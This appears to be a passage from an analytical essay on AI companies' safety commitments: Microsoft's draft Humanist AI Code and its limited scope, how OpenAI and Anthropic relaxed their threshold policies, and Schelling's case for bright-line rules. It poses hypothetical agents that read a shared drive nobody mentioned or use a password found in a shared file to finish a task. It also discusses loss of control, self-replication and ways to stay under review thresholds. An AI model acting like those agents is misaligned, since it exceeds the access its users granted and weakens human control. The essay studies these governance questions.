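Microsoft sells products that run on other companies' models as well as its own. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* reports that the Code will apply to the in-house MAI models, and the title of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) limits it in the same way. According to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, the MAI models handled tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook in mid-2026, a small fraction of the total. Even if the Code had been in force then, it would not have covered most of the AI work in those two programs.

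Other rules do apply to the partners' models, though none of them is a promise never to build anything.

| Rules | Do they govern an OpenAI or Anthropic model in a Microsoft product? |
|---|---|
| Humanist AI Code of Conduct (draft) | No |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | Only if Microsoft retrains the model heavily |
| Responsible AI Standard | Yes, as part of the product that Microsoft deploys |
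| Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct | Indirectly, since it binds the customers who use the service |
| The supplier's own threshold policy | Yes, but the supplier interprets it and can amend it |

Microsoft applies the *Framework*'s initial screening to a partner's model only if it fine-tunes the model (trains it further) with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If it doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations. The cluster that trained MAI-1-preview, at about 6 × 10^18 operations a second, would get there in

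3.3 × 10^24 / (6 × 10^18) ≈ 560,000 seconds,

or six and a half days. If Microsoft knew that the original model had taken 10^26 operations, the limit would be ten times higher and the cluster would need about 64 days. Learning more about a partner's model can therefore relax the rule considerably. The *Framework* also doesn't specify whether several smaller rounds of fine-tuning count together, so a team could stay under the limit by splitting the work.

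The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's general rulebook for AI, governs more of the company's AI work in practice. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), it covers the models, platforms and applications that the company develops and deploys. According to the report's web page, new chapters separate a developer's duties from a deployer's, so Microsoft has duties as a deployer even when it didn't train the model. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft staff supported pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, as well as more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, over 30% of which involved agents.

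Some of the controls in that report are containment in Suleyman's sense, so they work on any model, whatever it has learned. Microsoft can give each agent a verifiable identity, specify which tools it may use and under what conditions, require approval before an irreversible action, and revoke the agent.

Suppose that in 2027 an MAI model and a partner's model are both asked to tidy an inbox, and both start reading a shared drive that nobody mentioned. Only the MAI model has broken the Code, although the customer may not know or care which model was running. If Microsoft had blocked both agents from the drive, neither could have read it.

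Microsoft has for years treated its partners' models differently from its own. In its list of voluntary commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised that, before release, independent experts would red-team (deliberately attack) highly capable new models it trained itself. For OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, it promised to refer customers to the results OpenAI made available. Microsoft had some say over those models through the joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, and whose processes Microsoft dates to 2021. The unapproved tests in India showed that this say was limited in practice.

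Calling all this an evasion would be unfair, because Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models long before it wrote the Code and was open about what the Code covers. The gap should also shrink, because Suleyman has said he wants to reduce and eventually eliminate what Microsoft pays Anthropic. But The Decoder reports that Microsoft might make cheaper MAI models the default and sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's as premium extras. Customers would then pay more for the models the Code doesn't cover. Microsoft could fix this by making the Human Control Requirements a condition of purchase and running its Humanist AI Evaluations on every model it sells.

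### Keeping the words of a threshold

A developer with a threshold policy can avoid an awkward finding by deciding that a model doesn't need the usual scrutiny. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety results about three weeks after that, describing the first release as experimental. Both explanations may have been sincere, and GPT-4.1 was in some respects weaker than models OpenAI already sold, but each company decided for itself what its terms covered.

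The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published that same month leaves room for this. It covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. It is much stricter about weak testing. Testers must use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software, and must treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. These rules are detailed enough that a weak test would breach the framework rather than just evade it.

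A company can also track a danger without defining levels of risk for it. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control to the abilities it tracks, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *Framework* describes four levels of risk for weapons, hacking and autonomy, but none for loss of control. Microsoft is still researching how to test for it before release and how much risk to accept. Suleyman's red lines mostly concern this danger, but neither his essay nor the *Framework* specifies where an engineer should stop. Microsoft admits the gap, and its promise to pause if it can't mitigate a risk still applies, but staff would have to judge each case without defined levels.

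A threshold can loosen without anyone editing it if models are compared with whatever tools already exist. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to what is already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Suppose five companies each pledge not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than 5 percentage points over existing tools. Without AI, the chance is 5%. If each company in turn releases a model that adds 4 points, the chance rises to 25%, and none of them has crossed its limit. OpenAI avoids most of this problem in its biological threshold by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. Against a fixed baseline like that, the second release would have been over the limit, at 8 points.

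Safeguard requirements can be disputed in similar ways. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex seems to depend on a single phrase. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI lists protections against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale internal use. The neighbouring description of the risk refers to hacking skill "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI read this to mean that the protections are required only when a model has both abilities. The Midas Project has the stronger textual argument, since the condition appears in the description of the risk and not in the requirement. But OpenAI can reasonably say that a requirement should match the risk it addresses.

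### The rewrites of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI loosened its framework in several places on 15 April 2025. The best-known change is a clause on rivals. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
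- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

OpenAI gives the reason for the last condition as "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition on overall risk is stricter than it looks, if OpenAI applies it honestly. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts and a rival's stop 60%. An attacker who tries both, with independent chances, succeeds with probability

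1 − 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 41%.

If OpenAI lowered its protection to 61%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the attacker's chance would rise to about 63%. Lowering protection to 95% would raise that chance only to 43%. So the clause allows a modest relaxation but not a collapse, although OpenAI itself judges what counts as "meaningfully". Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained a similar escape clause in a footnote.

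OpenAI's changes to what it tracks got less attention and may matter more for loss of control. The earlier framework had a category for model autonomy. OpenAI still tracks self-improvement, but it made self-replication and long-range autonomy research categories, which have no thresholds. If a model shows that it can replicate itself and survive, the listed response is to start tracking self-replication. OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological risks a research category and removed persuasion from the framework.

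OpenAI gives its reasons in the document. It thought its account of how self-replication would cause harm was too immature to support a threshold. It noted that nuclear weapons require fissile material and classified knowledge, and that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The nuclear argument is persuasive, but the self-replication argument is weaker because it replaces a red line that scientists had drawn in Beijing a year earlier with a plan to draw one later.

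The company also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but by the end of November it had apparently not published a new version. This broke no promise, because the company had only stated an expectation. However, the existing framework had left the Critical safeguards to be worked out later.

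Anthropic's change in May 2025 was much narrower. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The earlier version required security that could stop theft of the model weights by employees with access to systems that process them. The new version excluded these "sophisticated insiders" from that requirement. Anthropic presented the change as minor, and there is a case for it, since theft by people who need the weights for their work is among the hardest to prevent.

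Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that a company shouldn't weaken a standard at the last minute so that it can meet it. He also doubted that the change was small, because a large share of the technical staff might have that kind of access and outside criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. The second objection is more serious because, if he is right, the weaker standard leaves a gap in the protection against outsiders that Anthropic still promised.

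Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, went further. It dropped Anthropic's promise, in place since 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic would now hold back only in certain competitive situations. Besides citing the collective action problem, the company argued that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, with security against the most capable states as the main example.

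Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise just as that time was approaching. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he understood the reasons but worried about danger building up gradually, without any single moment that would set off an alarm. He has a point, but Anthropic's argument about the strongest safeguards is also hard to dismiss, because a promise nobody can keep doesn't protect anyone. The company could have kept the promise for the safeguards it could provide and dropped it only for the rest.

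By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has no general promise to pause. In November Anthropic voluntarily postponed its next pretraining run, which is close to what the 2023 policy might have required, but nobody could have held it to account if it had gone ahead with the run.

### Why "none" is easier to defend than "not much"

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to expect this kind of erosion. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked why the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other when they used almost every other weapon. His answer was partly that "no gas" is a simple rule. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and the two sides had no good way to negotiate the answers. "No gas" was the one limit that each side could expect the other to recognise.

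The same logic applies to any limit of degree, because any figure invites a slightly higher one. Suppose a company promises to halt when its model can complete 40-hour projects alone. A year later it argues, plausibly, that a 48-hour project is hardly more dangerous than a 40-hour one. If it raises the limit by 20% five times, the limit becomes

40 × 1.2^5 ≈ 40 × 2.49 ≈ 100 hours.

Nobody would have accepted raising the threshold from 40 hours to 100 at once, but no single small increase looks unreasonable. If a company has promised never to let its models work unattended, everyone will notice the first exception.

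Schelling argued much the same about nuclear weapons. A small one may do less damage than a large conventional raid, yet governments have treated the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons as the line that matters. A limit based on kind rather than degree can therefore hold even when it corresponds poorly to the harm. But it also forbids some harmless things. For example, a rule that no AI may ever control money would stop an agent from running a vending machine.

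Schelling's examples had advantages that AI companies' pledges mostly lack. Soldiers could tell when an enemy had used gas, and their side could retaliate in kind. A company that secretly trains a forbidden system faces no such retaliation. The line between gas and no gas also existed before anyone agreed to it, whereas autonomy and self-improvement increase gradually. "No autonomy" would be a clear rule, but it would forbid products that Microsoft already sells, and "no high autonomy" is again a limit of degree. Schelling's argument therefore supports refusals such as "never give an agent its own bank account", but offers much less support for most of what Suleyman has said.

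A good argument for adjustable thresholds is that a company can relax one in public and explain why. But if an absolute promise becomes too hard to keep, the company has to abandon it completely or quietly reinterpret it. Anthropic's promise to pause is some evidence for this, since the company dropped it all at once. OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model, which sounded absolute, is also some evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical but couldn't rule it out, and it kept part of the work going under stricter security.

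Whether an absolute promise or an adjustable threshold is riskier depends on how far below the real danger the threshold starts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an absolute promise has a 90% chance of surviving each year, and that a threshold set at 40-hour projects rises by 20% a year. If real danger begins at 60-hour projects, the threshold is too high after three years, when it reaches 69 hours, while the absolute promise still has a 73% chance (0.9^3) of being in force. If danger begins at 120 hours, the threshold still protects people after five years, but there is a 41% chance that the company has dropped the absolute promise. A company that drops a promise usually replaces it with something else. Still, the example suggests that an adjustable limit needs to start well below the danger, and that an absolute promise needs to be one the company can keep without giving up much.

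### Promising alone

How hard a promise is to keep depends a good deal on competitors. If Alder alone refuses to sell agents that find their own work, and customers turn out to want them, Alder loses more sales as rivals' agents improve. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. The company dropped it partly because of competition, and had never halted training under it.

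One limit on Microsoft held for years, though it was unrelated to safety. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation". Microsoft couldn't drop the limit alone because OpenAI had a right to enforce it, and it ended when the two companies agreed new terms. No one has a comparable right to enforce Suleyman's red lines. A developer that wanted its pledge to last could write it into contracts with large customers, who would then have a reason to object if it changed.

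When Suleyman launched Microsoft's superintelligence team, he accepted that the company would have to give up some capability to keep people in charge, and called this "a very tough tradeoff" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). The draft Code accepts the same tradeoff. Companies that use thresholds are more inclined to ask for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic reserves its strictest recommendations for the industry as a whole, and OpenAI wants common limits on how far AI may exceed people.

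Albergotti gives a commercial reason why Microsoft's position could last. He argues that its business customers would be happy with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability. An office that wants its invoices processed correctly every time has little use for an agent that acts on its own initiative. If he is right, Microsoft gives up less than a company that sells mainly to researchers and programmers. He also notes that unpredictability is part of what makes today's models powerful, so customers who want both power and reliability may still be disappointed.

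Voluntary rules shared by several companies can also fail. If six companies make the same promise and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all six keep it is 0.9^6, or about 53%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since one defection makes the next more likely. This is a reason to want laws, which Amodei ultimately proposes.

The two camps are closer than their pledges suggest. Digital Trends reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, voiced support for Amodei's warnings the day before the Code appeared, and that Suleyman wanted laboratories to start coordinating on safety. According to ITPro, Microsoft asks in the consultation on the Code how it can "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints. Microsoft calls this perhaps the most important question of all, but hasn't said which should take priority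 if the two conflict.

So far Microsoft hasn't had to choose. The Code doesn't yet govern any model, and for most of 2026 Microsoft's models were too far behind for it to give up much by promising restraint. The Decoder reports that MAI-Thinking-1 was well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the benchmarks published at its launch, and roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from 2025.

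The gap has since narrowed, judging by MAI-2 Base's perplexity score, though perplexity is only a rough guide to how capable a finished agent would be. Microsoft could plausibly have a model near the frontier in 2027, when it intends to start using the Code to guide development.

Microsoft's customers could then compare its agent with a rival's. In the hospital stocktake, Microsoft's agent would stop at six in the morning with one storeroom uncounted, while a rival's might use the password from the shared file and finish the job. Some hospitals would probably buy the rival's agent.
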